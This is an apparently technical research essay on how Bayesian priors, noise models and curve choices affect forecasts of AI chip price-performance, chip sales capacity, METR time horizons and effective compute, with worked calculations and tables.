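| 10 | 1.64 | 1.24 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 2.09 | 1.34 |

The prior makes almost no difference to a forecast of next year's value, because next year's shock causes most of the error. Ten years ahead, it reduces a typical error from a factor of 3.1 to 2.4. It does so only if true growth rates fall around the prior's centre with the stated spread. A prior that is too narrow makes the calculated error smaller but the actual error larger.

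When the forecaster has to estimate K from the same data, the average squared error in units of the estimated K rises by a further factor of (T − 1)/(T − 3), which is 2 for five yearly changes. A prior on the growth rate doesn't reduce this factor because it contains no information about K. Using the noise of similar technologies to estimate K can avoid some of the increase.

### Recent chip prices again

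For AI chips, the standard error of 0.087 on the 2023 to 2025 trend assumes that the noise is temporary and independent. Epoch AI reports that chips bought in 2024 had 23% better performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and that the gain in 2025 was 91%, which are 0.30 and 0.93 doublings. Their standard deviation, 0.45, is a rough estimate of K. The first and last quarters are 2.75 years apart, so if shocks are permanent, the standard error of the growth rate is 0.45/√2.75 = 0.27.

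With the long-run prior of 0.407 doublings per year and a standard deviation of 0.10:

- Prior precision: 1/0.10² = 100
- Data precision: 1/0.27² = 13.7
- Posterior mean: (100 × 0.407 + 13.7 × 0.575) / 113.7 = 0.427 doublings per year
- Posterior doubling time: 1/0.427 = 2.3 years, compared with 2.0 under temporary noise

The 90% interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 3.7 years. The next table repeats the calculation for the other two prior widths.

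| Prior standard deviation | Doubling time, temporary noise (years) | Doubling time, permanent shocks (years) | Weight on the new data, permanent shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.5% |
| 0.10 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 12% |
| 0.20 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 35% |

With K = 0.45, a prior of 0.10 carries as much weight as 20 years of chip data, so a series that began in 2023 would not match it until about 2043.

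Two yearly gains are a very weak basis for estimating K, but other estimates give similar posteriors. Farmer and Lafond's relation gives a K of 0.47 at the recent growth rate and 0.34 at the long-run rate. Epoch AI's quarterly averages give 0.28 if the quarterly changes are independent, which they are not. Even a K of 0.28 gives a posterior doubling time of 2.2 years with the 0.10 prior.

The fitted slope of 0.575 doublings per year is also slightly too high for this model, because under a random walk the estimated growth rate depends only on the first and last data points. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, or 0.49 doublings per year. Using 0.49 raises the posterior doubling time from 2.3 to 2.4 years.

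Permanent shocks also make the growth rate estimated from the long-run record less precise. For the GPUs of 2006 to 2021, the K of 0.34 implies a standard error of 0.34/√15 = 0.09 on the average growth rate, more than four times the 0.02 from the fitted line. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.10 is therefore about as precise as 15 years of random-walk data allow. When shocks are permanent and the old and new data come from the same process, a prior built from an old record has the same weight as new data covering the same number of years.

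### The case for temporary noise

The best argument for temporary noise is that much of the scatter in AI data comes from measurement error. An error in the estimated price of a 2023 chip does not affect the true performance per dollar in 2025. Epoch AI estimates prices from reported transactions, executives' statements and order values, and takes the geometric mean when it has only a range. Actual prices also vary with the customer, order size and timing. Estimates of training compute have similar errors. Farmer and Lafond's records contain measurement errors too, but a price quoted each year for polyester fibre is probably easier to get right.

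The scatter between models released at the same time is also temporary, because a small image model doesn't affect how much compute the next frontier model will use.

Chip releases are lumpy as well. If the steps between generations follow a steady trend, treating a flat year and the jump after it as permanent shocks exaggerates the uncertainty. A delay is a temporary shock if the late chip includes the extra progress expected over that time, so that the series catches up, but a permanent one if it pushes back every later generation by the same amount.

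Most real series probably contain both kinds of noise, and if the two are independent their variances add:

variance of the slope ≈ 12σ²/(fT³) + K²/T

Geophysicists who use GPS to measure how fast the ground moves have the same problem and use the same terms. *GPS Noise, Noise Models and Sources* (Calais) gives a version that also includes flicker noise, which falls between the temporary and permanent kinds. *Noise in GPS Coordinate Time Series* (Mao, Harrison and Dixon, 1999) found that temporary plus flicker noise fitted the position records best, and that assuming purely temporary noise can understate the error in a station's velocity by a factor of 5 to 11.

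The first term of the combined formula shrinks much faster than the second, so even small permanent shocks eventually account for most of the variance. With σ = 0.3, K = 0.1 and quarterly data, this happens after 5.2 years. For a prior of 0.10, the data reach 50% of the weight after 3.4 years, close to the 3.0 years for temporary noise alone, but reaching 90% takes 11 years instead of 6.2. A forecaster with three years of data can therefore be nearly right to ignore a small permanent component, but can become badly overconfident if they still ignore it after a decade.

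### Telling the two apart in a short series

The correlation between consecutive changes can help distinguish temporary noise from a random walk. When noise is temporary and independent, a high reading causes a rise and then a fall, so consecutive changes have a correlation of −0.5. In a plain random walk, the correlation is zero. The standard error of an estimated correlation is roughly 1/√n for n changes, so separating −0.5 from zero by 2.5 standard errors takes about 25 changes, or more than six years of quarterly data.

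A second test compares the variance of one-year changes with that of five-year changes. The five-year variance is no larger if the noise is temporary, but five times as large if the series follows a random walk. Few AI series are long enough for this test, because a ten-year record contains only two five-year changes that don't overlap.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, ran several standard tests on 51 products. They related cost to cumulative production instead of time, but the choice between the two kinds of noise is the same. The Durbin-Watson statistic is near 2 when the errors around a fitted line are independent and near 0 when they drift slowly. For about half the products, it was lower than R², the share of variation the line explains, which is a sign that the fit may be spurious. The errors around the line also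 generally had a higher variance than the errors in a model of yearly changes, which is evidence for permanent shocks. Lafond and colleagues caution that such tests are unreliable in small samples. Their data also largely resemble Farmer and Lafond's, so the two studies are not independent.

The same checks lead to the same conclusion for the 12 quarterly averages in Epoch AI's chip data. The Durbin-Watson statistic is 0.40 and R² is 0.86. The variance of the errors is 0.049 around the fitted line and 0.019 for the quarterly changes. Consecutive quarterly changes have a correlation of about +0.6, more than three standard errors from the −0.5 that independent temporary noise would produce. These results rule out independent noise around a line, but separating permanent shocks from a product cycle that takes two or three years to return to the line would require several full cycles of data.

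Satellite measurements show that a short record can mislead. In simulations that Calais reproduces, random-walk noise can go undetected in a year of daily positions. Dmitrieva and Segall (2015), in *New estimates of time-dependent noise and velocity uncertainties*, write that this noise is especially hard to estimate but has a large effect on the uncertainty of the rate. According to *Methods for rapidly estimating velocity precision from GNSS time series* (2020), two methods that avoid the full calculation understate the uncertainty by a factor of 3 to 5 when the noise is a random walk. Weatherhead and colleagues found that a few years of data were enough to estimate the variance of temporary noise but not its correlation. For ozone measurements at Tateno in Japan, they calculated that detecting a given trend would take about 14 years. If they had estimated the correlation from only two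 years of data, the 95% interval for that figure would have been 9 to 20 years.

A forecaster unsure whether to assume temporary noise or permanent shocks can calculate the posterior under each assumption and average the growth rates, weighted by the odds. For chips with the 0.10 prior, the posterior means are 0.503 doublings per year under temporary noise and 0.427 under permanent shocks. Equal odds give 0.465, a doubling time of 2.15 years. Odds of three to one for permanent shocks, which the hindcasts and the chip data make reasonable, give 0.446, or 2.24 years.

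## What to do when the recent trend contradicts the prior

The precision formula averages the prior mean and the new slope even when they are too far apart for both to be right. For chip price-performance, they were close enough for an average to make sense. Two other AI series have moved much further from their earlier rates. The length of task that AI models can complete, called their time horizon, has grown faster than its long-run trend, while growth in newly sold AI computing capacity, measured in doublings per year, has fallen to about half its 2023 rate.

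### Time horizons grew faster

METR (2026), a research group that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures time horizons with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It first estimates how long each task takes a skilled human. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, p is the model's chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

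METR estimated in March 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. In January 2026 it published new estimates from a larger set of tasks. It did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the long fit in the second row below combines their old results with the new ones. The last column converts METR's figures.

| Period | Task set | Doubling time (days) | Interval (days) | Doublings per year |
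|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Old | 196 | 162 to 223 | 1.87 |
| Since 2019 | New | 197 | none | 1.86 |
| Since 2023 | Old | 165 | 129 to 211 | 2.21 |
| Since 2023 | New | 131 | 107 to 161 | 2.79 |
| Since 2024 | Old | 109 | none | 3.35 |
| Since 2024 | New | 89 | none | 4.12 |

In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated its recent time-horizon estimates by up to a quarter, but the trend hardly changed. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which summarizes METR's results file, gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. The writer Dror Poleg gives 188 days for the whole series, using the same file.

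Growth is faster over shorter windows, which is what a speed-up would produce, but the evidence for a distinct break is weaker than the table suggests. In reply to a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's public data, a data science student refitted the data with a trend line that could bend once. The bend fell in early 2024, and the line after it was more than seven times as steep as the line before. The student then compared the bent and straight lines using Bayesian stacking, which weights models by how well they predict data left out of the fit. The bent line got 64% of the weight, which the student called a lean and not a clear win.

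METR itself fits a single exponential. On its live results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR justifies this by noting that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. The comparison did not include an exponential whose rate changes partway through, so it doesn't show whether the growth rate has changed.

### Chip capacity grew more slowly

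Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales*, the documentation for its sales database, defines a chip's H100-equivalent as its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's earlier fit to the capacity sold in each quarter from 2022 to 2025 gave growth of 3.3 times per year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That is 1.72 doublings per year, with a standard error of 0.18.

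In October 2026, Juniewicz and You replaced the single growth rate with two in a short analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Quarterly sales of computing power grew roughly sixfold per year in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, a drop from 2.58 to 1.32 doublings per year. Both rates lie outside the interval of the earlier fit, which assumes a single trend line.

The quarterly table used for the earlier fit supports the two rates. Between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023, the capacity sold by Nvidia and Google grew 5.9-fold. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the capacity sold by all the makers in the table grew 2.9-fold. Epoch AI separately estimated that newly installed computing power grew 2.7-fold in 2025.

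A single line fitted to the data in the table can overstate growth, because AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter only in the first quarter of 2024, when they add a third to the capacity sold by Nvidia and Google. Epoch AI considers the effect on the growth rate likely minimal, because these makers accounted for less than 10% of production by then. But a jump that size in the middle of a four-year series can add up to 0.16 doublings per year to the fitted slope, which is nearly one standard error.

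The drop to 2.5 is well supported, but any further slowing since 2024 is not. Epoch AI found some evidence of it, though the evidence was not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, shows up in sales.

### Checking for a conflict

A forecaster can test for a conflict before updating. If the true rate comes from a normal prior with mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀, and the fitted slope b misses the true rate by an error with standard deviation s, then b should fall around m₀ with variance s₀² + s². The number of standard deviations between them is

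z = (b − m₀) / √(s₀² + s²)

The rest of this section uses one stipulated example based on time horizons. The prior has its centre at a 7-month doubling time, or 1.71 doublings per year, and a standard deviation of 0.3. The data are METR's fit since 2023, with a slope of 2.79. Its interval of 107 to 161 days converts to a standard error of 0.29. So

z = (2.79 − 1.71) / √(0.3² + 0.29²) = 2.6

If the prior and the standard error were both right, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 1% of the time.

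That 1% overstates the conflict for two reasons. Anyone who picks a starting year after looking at the chart will tend to pick one that makes the recent trend look unusual. The standard error also leaves out some measurement uncertainty. When METR changed its task set, its estimate for the period since 2023 rose by 0.58 doublings per year, even though most of the tasks stayed the same. Adding a mismatch term of 0.3 to the variance, as for the chip series above, lowers z to 2.1 and raises the probability to about 4%.

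The example also simplifies the real problem, because METR's 7-month trend includes models released since 2023. A prior that used none of the new data would be based on three models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and could not be as tight as 0.3.

A large z means that the prior, the data, or both are wrong, or that an unlikely event happened, but the forecaster can't determine which from z alone.

### What a normal prior does

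With a normal prior, the two sources in the example have almost the same precision, 11.1 for the prior and 11.9 for the data. The posterior mean is therefore near the midpoint of their means, at 2.27 doublings per year, or a doubling every 161 days. The posterior standard deviation is 0.21 doublings per year, and the 90% interval for the doubling time runs from 140 to 190 days.

That interval excludes both the prior's 7 months (213 days) and the data's 131 days, so the forecaster ends up fairly sure that both estimates are wrong. Averaging them would be reasonable if each had a moderate error in the opposite direction. But if the rate really changed, or the recent measurements are misleading, the truth is probably near one of the two estimates.

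### A mixture prior

A mixture prior allows for the possibility that the old record no longer applies. For example, a forecaster might give 80% probability to the prior above and 20% to a much wider normal distribution with the same centre and a standard deviation of 1.5. The wider distribution covers the case in which the old record no longer applies and the new rate could be almost anything between zero and about 4 doublings per year.

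The update has two steps. Each part of the prior gets its own normal update, as if it were the only prior. Then the weights change according to how well each part predicted the data. A part with standard deviation s_k assigned the observed slope the probability density

L_k = exp[ −(b − m₀)² / 2V_k ] / √(2πV_k), where V_k = s_k² + s²

and its new weight is

new weight of part k = (old weight × L_k) / (sum of old weight × L over all parts)

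In the example:

- Narrow part: V = 0.174, L = 0.034, old weight times L = 0.8 × 0.034 = 0.027
- Wide part: V = 2.33, L = 0.204, old weight times L = 0.2 × 0.204 = 0.041
- New weight of the wide part: 0.041 / (0.027 + 0.041) = 60%

The narrow part gives the earlier 2.27, and the wide part, which barely pulls the estimate away from the data, gives 2.75. Their weighted average is 2.56 doublings per year, or a doubling every 143 days. The standard deviation is 0.35, so with the mixture, unlike the simple formula, uncertainty increases when the prior and the recent data conflict. The 90% interval runs from 116 to 181 days.

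When the data agree with the prior, the wide part loses weight instead. A slope of exactly 1.71 would have cut its weight from 20% to 6%, because that part had spread its probability over many rates that did not occur.

The forecaster has to choose two new numbers, the starting weight and the width of the wide part. The width matters little here, since a standard deviation of 0.6 gives 150 days and one of 3 gives 145. The starting weight matters more, since 5% gives 153 days and 50% gives 136. This weight is the forecaster's probability that the growth rate has changed substantially since the old record, so the history of other technologies is relevant evidence. Farmer and Lafond found only a few clear breaks in their cost records, which is a reason to choose a weight well below 50%.

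### Heavy-tailed priors

A Student t prior has a similar effect with a single formula. It is a mixture of infinitely many normal distributions with the same centre and different widths. The forecaster chooses its degrees of freedom, ν.

The difference from a normal prior lies in how hard the prior pulls on the estimate. A normal likelihood shifts by s² times the slope of the logarithm of the prior. If u is the distance from the prior's centre, that slope is

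- normal prior: −u / s₀²
- t prior: −(ν + 1)u / (νs₀² + u²)

The pull of a normal prior grows in proportion to the distance u, while the pull of a t prior peaks at u = s₀√ν and then declines. With ν = 3 and s₀ = 0.3, the peak is at 0.52 doublings per year. At 1.08, the distance in the example, the t prior pulls about a quarter as hard as the normal one.

The table compares the three priors for the three recent doubling times from METR's fits. It uses a standard error of 0.29 throughout, which is probably too small for the last row, where METR published no interval. The t results come from numerical integration.

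| Doubling time in the data (days) | Normal prior | 80/20 mixture | t prior, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 185 | 183 | 182 |
| 131 | 161 | 143 | 146 |
| 89 | 123 | 91 | 92 |

The choice of prior makes almost no difference for the mild disagreement in the first row. In the last row, the mixture and t priors give the old record almost no weight, while the normal prior gives a rate of 123 days, far from any measured value.

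If the prior has heavy tails, the posterior mostly follows the data when the prior and the data conflict. The forecaster can instead keep the prior normal and apply the 80/20 mixture to the data, with a 20% chance that a measurement problem raises the slope's standard error to 1.5. The same calculation then gives a doubling time of 186 days instead of 143. So the answer depends on which source the forecaster considers more likely to be wrong. If both have heavy tails, the posterior can have two peaks, with its mean in the low-probability region between them. The forecaster should then report both peaks.

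### Letting the growth rate drift

All of these priors assume that there is one growth rate to find. Another approach is to let the rate change a little every year. The model has two lines:

x(t) = g(t) + n(t)

g(t+1) = g(t) + v(t)

Here x(t) is the growth observed in year t, in doublings, and g(t) is the underlying rate that year. The noise n has standard deviation K, and the yearly change in the rate, v, has standard deviation q.

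P is the variance of the forecaster's estimate of the rate just before a new year's data arrive. The update has two steps.

- The new year adds information. By the precision formula, the variance falls to P × K² / (P + K²), and the new observation gets a weight of w = P / (P + K²).
- The rate then drifts before the next year, which adds q² to the variance.

After some years the information gained and the information lost balance, and P stops changing. Setting P equal to its own value a year later gives

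P = P × K² / (P + K²) + q²

Multiplying out by P + K² leaves a quadratic, P² − q²P − q²K² = 0, and its positive solution is

P = [ q² + √(q⁴ + 4q²K²) ] / 2

With K = 0.3 and q = 0.1, P is 0.0354. The weight on each new year is 0.0354 / (0.0354 + 0.09) = 28%, and the variance after the update is 0.28 × 0.09 = 0.0254, a standard deviation of 0.16. The update rule becomes very simple:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.28 × (this year's growth − old estimate)

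If the rate were constant, 3.5 years of data would bring the standard deviation down to 0.16, and further years would lower it more. When the rate drifts, 0.16 is a floor, because old observations describe a rate that has since changed. For small drift, w is roughly q/K and the floor is roughly √(qK).

| Yearly drift in the rate (q) | Weight on each new year | Floor on the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
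| 0.03 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 28% | 0.16 |
| 0.30 | 62% | 0.24 |

The starting prior also loses influence much faster. The next table shows this for a prior with a standard deviation of 0.1, which would carry as much weight as 9 years of data if the rate were constant.

| Years of new data | Weight left on the prior, constant rate | Weight left on the prior, drift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
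| 3 | 75% | 58% |
| 5 | 64% | 32% |
| 10 | 47% | 6% |

This weakens the earlier finding that, under permanent shocks, new data may need many decades to outweigh a tight prior, because that finding assumed a constant growth rate. If the rate drifts, a belief about the rate in 2020 soon becomes irrelevant, although newer data never determine the current rate precisely either. Drift also raises the typical error of a ten-year forecast from 0.95 doublings, for a known constant rate, to 2.7 doublings, or a factor of 6.5.

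A model that assumes steady drift adapts too slowly to sudden changes. Suppose a forecaster of chip capacity had estimated 2.58 doublings per year at the end of 2023 and then saw two years of growth at 1.32. With a weight of 28%, the estimate falls to 2.23 and then to 1.97, which still implies almost fourfold growth per year. A drift of 0.3 brings it down to 1.51, or 2.8-fold growth, but a forecaster who uses a drift that large in quiet years will overreact to ordinary noise. Giving the yearly changes heavy tails, so that most are small and a few are large, applies the mixture idea again and avoids some of this.

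The model can also pull the rate back towards a long-run average m:

g(t+1) = m + ρ(g(t) − m) + v(t)

with ρ between 0 and 1. Here a prior on m never becomes irrelevant, and any unusual rate is a temporary surge. If ρ is 0.5, half of the gap disappears every year. For time horizons, with a long-run rate of 1.71 and a current rate of 2.79, this predicts 6.1 doublings over the next three years, a 68-fold increase. Growth at 1.71 throughout would give 35-fold, and growth at 2.79 would give 330-fold. Which model is right therefore matters much more than the exact width of the prior.

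### Noise, surge or lasting change in time horizons

Measurement error probably explains some of the faster growth. METR analysed its own modelling choices in March 2026 and found that most reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models. Using only tasks with private content lowers the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Using other success curves lowers recent models' horizons by up to 35%. The longest estimates of human task times are also likely to be too high, and correcting them might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though anything from 0 to 60% is possible. The new task set has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, but METR has timed humans on only five of them.

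These errors are too small to restore the 7-month trend. METR's January estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023, was 3.5 minutes. Doubling every 7 months from there gives a horizon of about 1.8 hours for the best model in February 2026. Even after a 60% cut, Opus 4.6's horizon is 4.8 hours. Starting from the upper bound of GPT-4's estimate, 6.9 minutes, would raise the trend's prediction to about 3.6 hours. The 7-month trend therefore fits only if the errors at both ends are close to their limits. Such errors could much more easily change the 89-day doubling time since 2024, which is based on models from a short period and has no uncertainty interval.

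The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that the recent surge is temporary. It puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months and attributes it to the rapid scaling of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. Developers could quickly multiply the computing power they spent on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it takes up a sizable share, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget, so the post expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to the 7-month rate. Two years at 3.5 months would still leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have, and that gain would remain after growth slowed. Epoch AI noted in its review of 2025 that developers had said early that year they could keep up the pace of scaling for only one or two years.

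Readers of the post pointed to the 80% horizon as further evidence. It rose quickly with the first reinforcement-learning models, then seemed to return to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. But METR found that the alternative curve shapes that lower recent 50% horizons also raise 80% horizons, by up to 100%, so the gap between the two trends may come partly from the choice of curve.

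As evidence for a lasting change, the post notes that Epoch AI's index of general capability also began to grow about twice as fast in early 2024. This counts against an explanation based only on METR's tasks, but it does little to distinguish a temporary surge from a lasting change, because reinforcement learning would have raised scores on both measures. The post considers a slowdown most likely, but says growth could speed up further if AI tools make research inside the companies much faster.

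METR's measurements may not soon resolve a conflict between the recent trend and the prior. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its results page that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A forecaster can still include a model beyond that limit by using the probability that its horizon exceeds 16 hours as its likelihood. This can show that growth has not stopped, but not whether the doubling time is 90 or 130 days.

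### Noise, surge or lasting change in chip capacity

Measurement error is a poor explanation for the fall in chip growth. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Nvidia's H100 sales in the last quarter of 2023 extends about 0.25 doublings to either side, and the interval for a year earlier is similar. If the errors are independent, the interval for growth between the two quarters extends about 0.35 doublings to either side, far less than the fall of 1.26 doublings. Noise is still a good explanation for the possible further slowing since 2024, which Epoch AI could not distinguish from chance.

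In the quarterly table, 2023 appears to be the unusual year. Nvidia's sales of computing power grew by only 8% between the second and fourth quarters of 2022, before its H100 became widely available, then grew 5.8-fold over the next year. Nvidia sold 2.7 times as many chips, and the average chip was 2.2 times as powerful because buyers switched from the A100 to the H100. Demand rose after ChatGPT just as a new chip generation arrived. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the wider boom similarly, as the release of potential that had built up before 2022. Existing chip factories could switch from gaming chips to AI chips, a one-time gain that was much faster than building new factories.

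On this reading, a prior based on 2023 alone should have been very wide, and the forecaster should give little weight to the surge when estimating current growth. But the 2.5-fold rate may not be the long-run rate either. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the number of AI chips Nvidia sold fell slightly, from 1.07 million to 1.03 million, but their total computing capacity grew 2.9-fold because the new Blackwell chips count for about 2.5 H100s each. As with price-performance, that growth may slow once buyers finish switching to Blackwell.

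Supply limits could make the slowdown last. According to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*, the makers of chips, networking gear and cooling equipment have invested far too little to keep up with demand, and there aren't enough chips to fill the data centres under construction. The price of renting an H100 had risen by around 30% in about half a year, which suggests that demand exceeded supply. Recent data point the other way. Epoch AI reports that shipments of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's earlier table has about 0.8 million for the third quarter of 2025, so growth over the full year was about 2.5 times, the same as the current trend.

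The size of the slowdown also depends on the measure: capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language account of that Epoch AI analysis, gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the agent figure. The agent measure also counts memory and the speed of connections between chips, both of which improved in Blackwell chips. It is estimated from specifications, and in a test with one model, the actual throughput of Nvidia's GB300 was about half the estimate. Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow as well. It estimates that moving from the H200 to the GB300 increased capacity per chip eightfold, and that moving to Rubin will increase it about 2.2-fold.

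## How the prior moves forecast dates

Forecasters often want to know when a technology will reach some level, not how fast it grows. If the quantity still has to grow F-fold, it needs N = log₂F more doublings. At g doublings per year, the wait is

t = N / g

A 1,000-fold gain takes 9.97 doublings. For chip price-performance, the three priors centred on the long-run rate gave posterior means of 0.415, 0.503 and 0.548 doublings per year. The table converts these rates to waiting times for a 1,000-fold gain, counted from the end of 2025.

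| Prior standard deviation | Median wait (years) | 90% interval (years) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 24 | 22 to 26 | 2050 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 16 to 25 | 2045 |
| 0.20 | 18 | 15 to 24 | 2044 |

The tightest and loosest priors have the same centre and are updated with the same data, but their median dates are six years apart. All three dates fall after the mid-2030s, when Epoch AI expects GPUs to become much harder to improve, so the actual wait could well be longer.

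The effect of a small change in the rate follows from differentiating the formula:

Δt ≈ −(N / g²) × Δg

At 0.41 doublings per year, a change of 0.01 in the rate moves the date of a 1,000-fold gain by seven months. At 2.32 doublings per year, the recent rate for training compute, the same change moves the date by a week. Priors on slow technologies therefore need much more care when the forecast is a date.

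### Why the dates are skewed

Forecast dates are skewed, as doubling times are, because both have the growth rate in the denominator. In the middle row of the table, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the growth rate are equally far from 0.503, but the corresponding dates are 5.4 years later and 3.5 years earlier than the median date.

The mean date may not exist at all. If f is the probability density of the growth rate, the density of the wait is

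f(N/t) × N / t²

For very long waits, N/t is close to zero, so the density of the wait is roughly f(0) × N / t². The mean is the integral of t times this density, and the integral of 1/t grows without limit. A normal posterior always has some density at zero, so its mean wait is, strictly, undefined.

The possibility of a zero or negative growth rate hardly matters for chips, because zero is more than seven standard deviations from the posterior mean. It does matter for Epoch AI's fit to the training compute of notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, which has a slope of 2.14 doublings per year and a standard error of 0.90. The median wait for a 1,000-fold gain is 4.7 years, with a 90% interval of 2.8 to 15, but there is about a 1% chance that the rate is zero or negative and the gain never comes. Capping the wait makes its mean finite, but the mean then depends on the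 cap. Raising the cap from 100 to 1,000 years adds about 8 years to the mean, mostly because of the cases with no gain.

Medians and other quantiles don't have this problem. A faster rate always means an earlier date, so the 95th percentile of the rate gives the 5th percentile of the date. An outcome of "never" counts as a very late date.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, had the same difficulty with a ratio of two uncertain parameters. Their best estimate of the ratio for the US economy was 0.245, with a bootstrap standard error of 17.4. They explain that the standard error should be infinite, because the ratio of two roughly normal quantities has no finite variance. When they kept only the draws with a positive numerator, the standard error fell to 0.056.

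The spread of dates also grows as the expected date moves later. It is roughly N × s / g², where s is the posterior standard deviation of the rate, so halving the rate quadruples the spread. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts when AI will automate its own development, told a reader that it might likewise become less confident if its dates moved later, because the uncertainty would spread over more years.

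Future shocks also widen the spread of arrival dates. If the shocks are permanent with yearly standard deviation K, and the forecaster knows the rate g exactly, the time to complete N doublings has a standard deviation of √(N × K² / g³). This is 5.1 years for chips, using the permanent-shock posterior (0.427 doublings per year) and a K of 0.45. Uncertainty about the rate contributes another 5.1 years, and the two combine to a standard deviation of about 7 years around a central wait of 23. The gap between the tightest and loosest priors is smaller than this combined standard deviation.

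### Dilution

Chip prices are only one input to AI progress. Many forecasts use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. When quantities multiply, their growth rates in doublings add:

G = g(spending) + g(chips) + g(algorithms)

Epoch AI reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold per year (1.81 doublings) and training compute 5-fold (2.32 doublings). The difference, 0.51 doublings per year, is roughly the contribution of cheaper computing, and it is very close to the posterior of 0.503. Algorithmic efficiency adds about 1.6 doublings per year if the pooled estimate uses the wider interval for the 2024 language-model study. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency together then grow by about 3.9 doublings per year.

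Switching from the tightest chip prior to the loosest changes the chip rate by 0.13, about 3% of the total rate. A 1,000-fold gain in effective compute takes 2.6 years under one prior and 2.5 under the other, a difference of about a month.

The next table shows how many years the same gain takes as the other inputs slow down. The 0.6 in the third row is the upper end of what Gundlach and colleagues could account for in small-scale experiments.

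| Spending growth (doublings per year) | Algorithmic growth | Prior 0.02 | Prior 0.10 | Prior 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.81 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 20 | 18 |

Spending growth has to slow eventually, since 3.5-fold annual growth multiplies the cost of a training run by 1,000 in five and a half years. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold per year until 2029, and annual growth then falls from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. At 2-fold growth, the gap between the two chip priors is already 13% of compute growth. If algorithmic progress slows too, the forecast will move from the first row of the table towards the third.

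The algorithmic rate deserves more attention than the chip prior in forecasts of the next few years. Its standard error is about 0.6 doublings per year, more than four times the gap between the chip priors. Moving the rate one standard error either way gives a wait of 2.2 to 3.0 years in the first row.

### Curves that fit equally well

The calculations so far assume a constant growth rate. Some forecasters think the prior on the shape of the curve, meaning whether growth in doublings per year stays steady, speeds up or levels off, matters much more than the centre or width of the prior on the rate. The best-known case is METR's time-horizon data.

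Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, refitted METR's data with a model from educational testing. Such a model gives each student an ability and each exam question a difficulty, along with a number for how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. Moss treated the AI models as students and METR's tasks as questions. A task's expected difficulty rises with the time a human needs to complete it, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

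Moss then modeled ability over time with four curves. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. A quadratic speeds up, a power law can speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off. Moss scored each curve by how well it predicted observations left out of the fit, and the scores differed by at most about 6 points. The table shows when the 50% horizon reaches one month and when it reaches 125 years, which Moss used as one possible requirement for automating coding.

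| Curve | One month, mean date | One month, 95% interval | 125 years, mean date | 125 years, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 to May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 to Oct 2033 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 to Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 to Jan 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 to Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 to Mar 2032 |

The saturating curve almost never reaches either level. Replacing the straight line with the quadratic moves the mean date for 125 years earlier by 31 months. That shift is larger than the 95% interval under the straight line, which reflects uncertainty about the rate and is 28 months wide.

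Going from one month to 125 years is a 1,500-fold increase, or 10.6 doublings. The increase takes 46 months on the straight line, which matches the 4.3-month doubling time Moss estimated for that curve. On the quadratic it takes 25 months, or about 2.4 months per doubling. At METR's older doubling time of 7 months, it would take more than six years.

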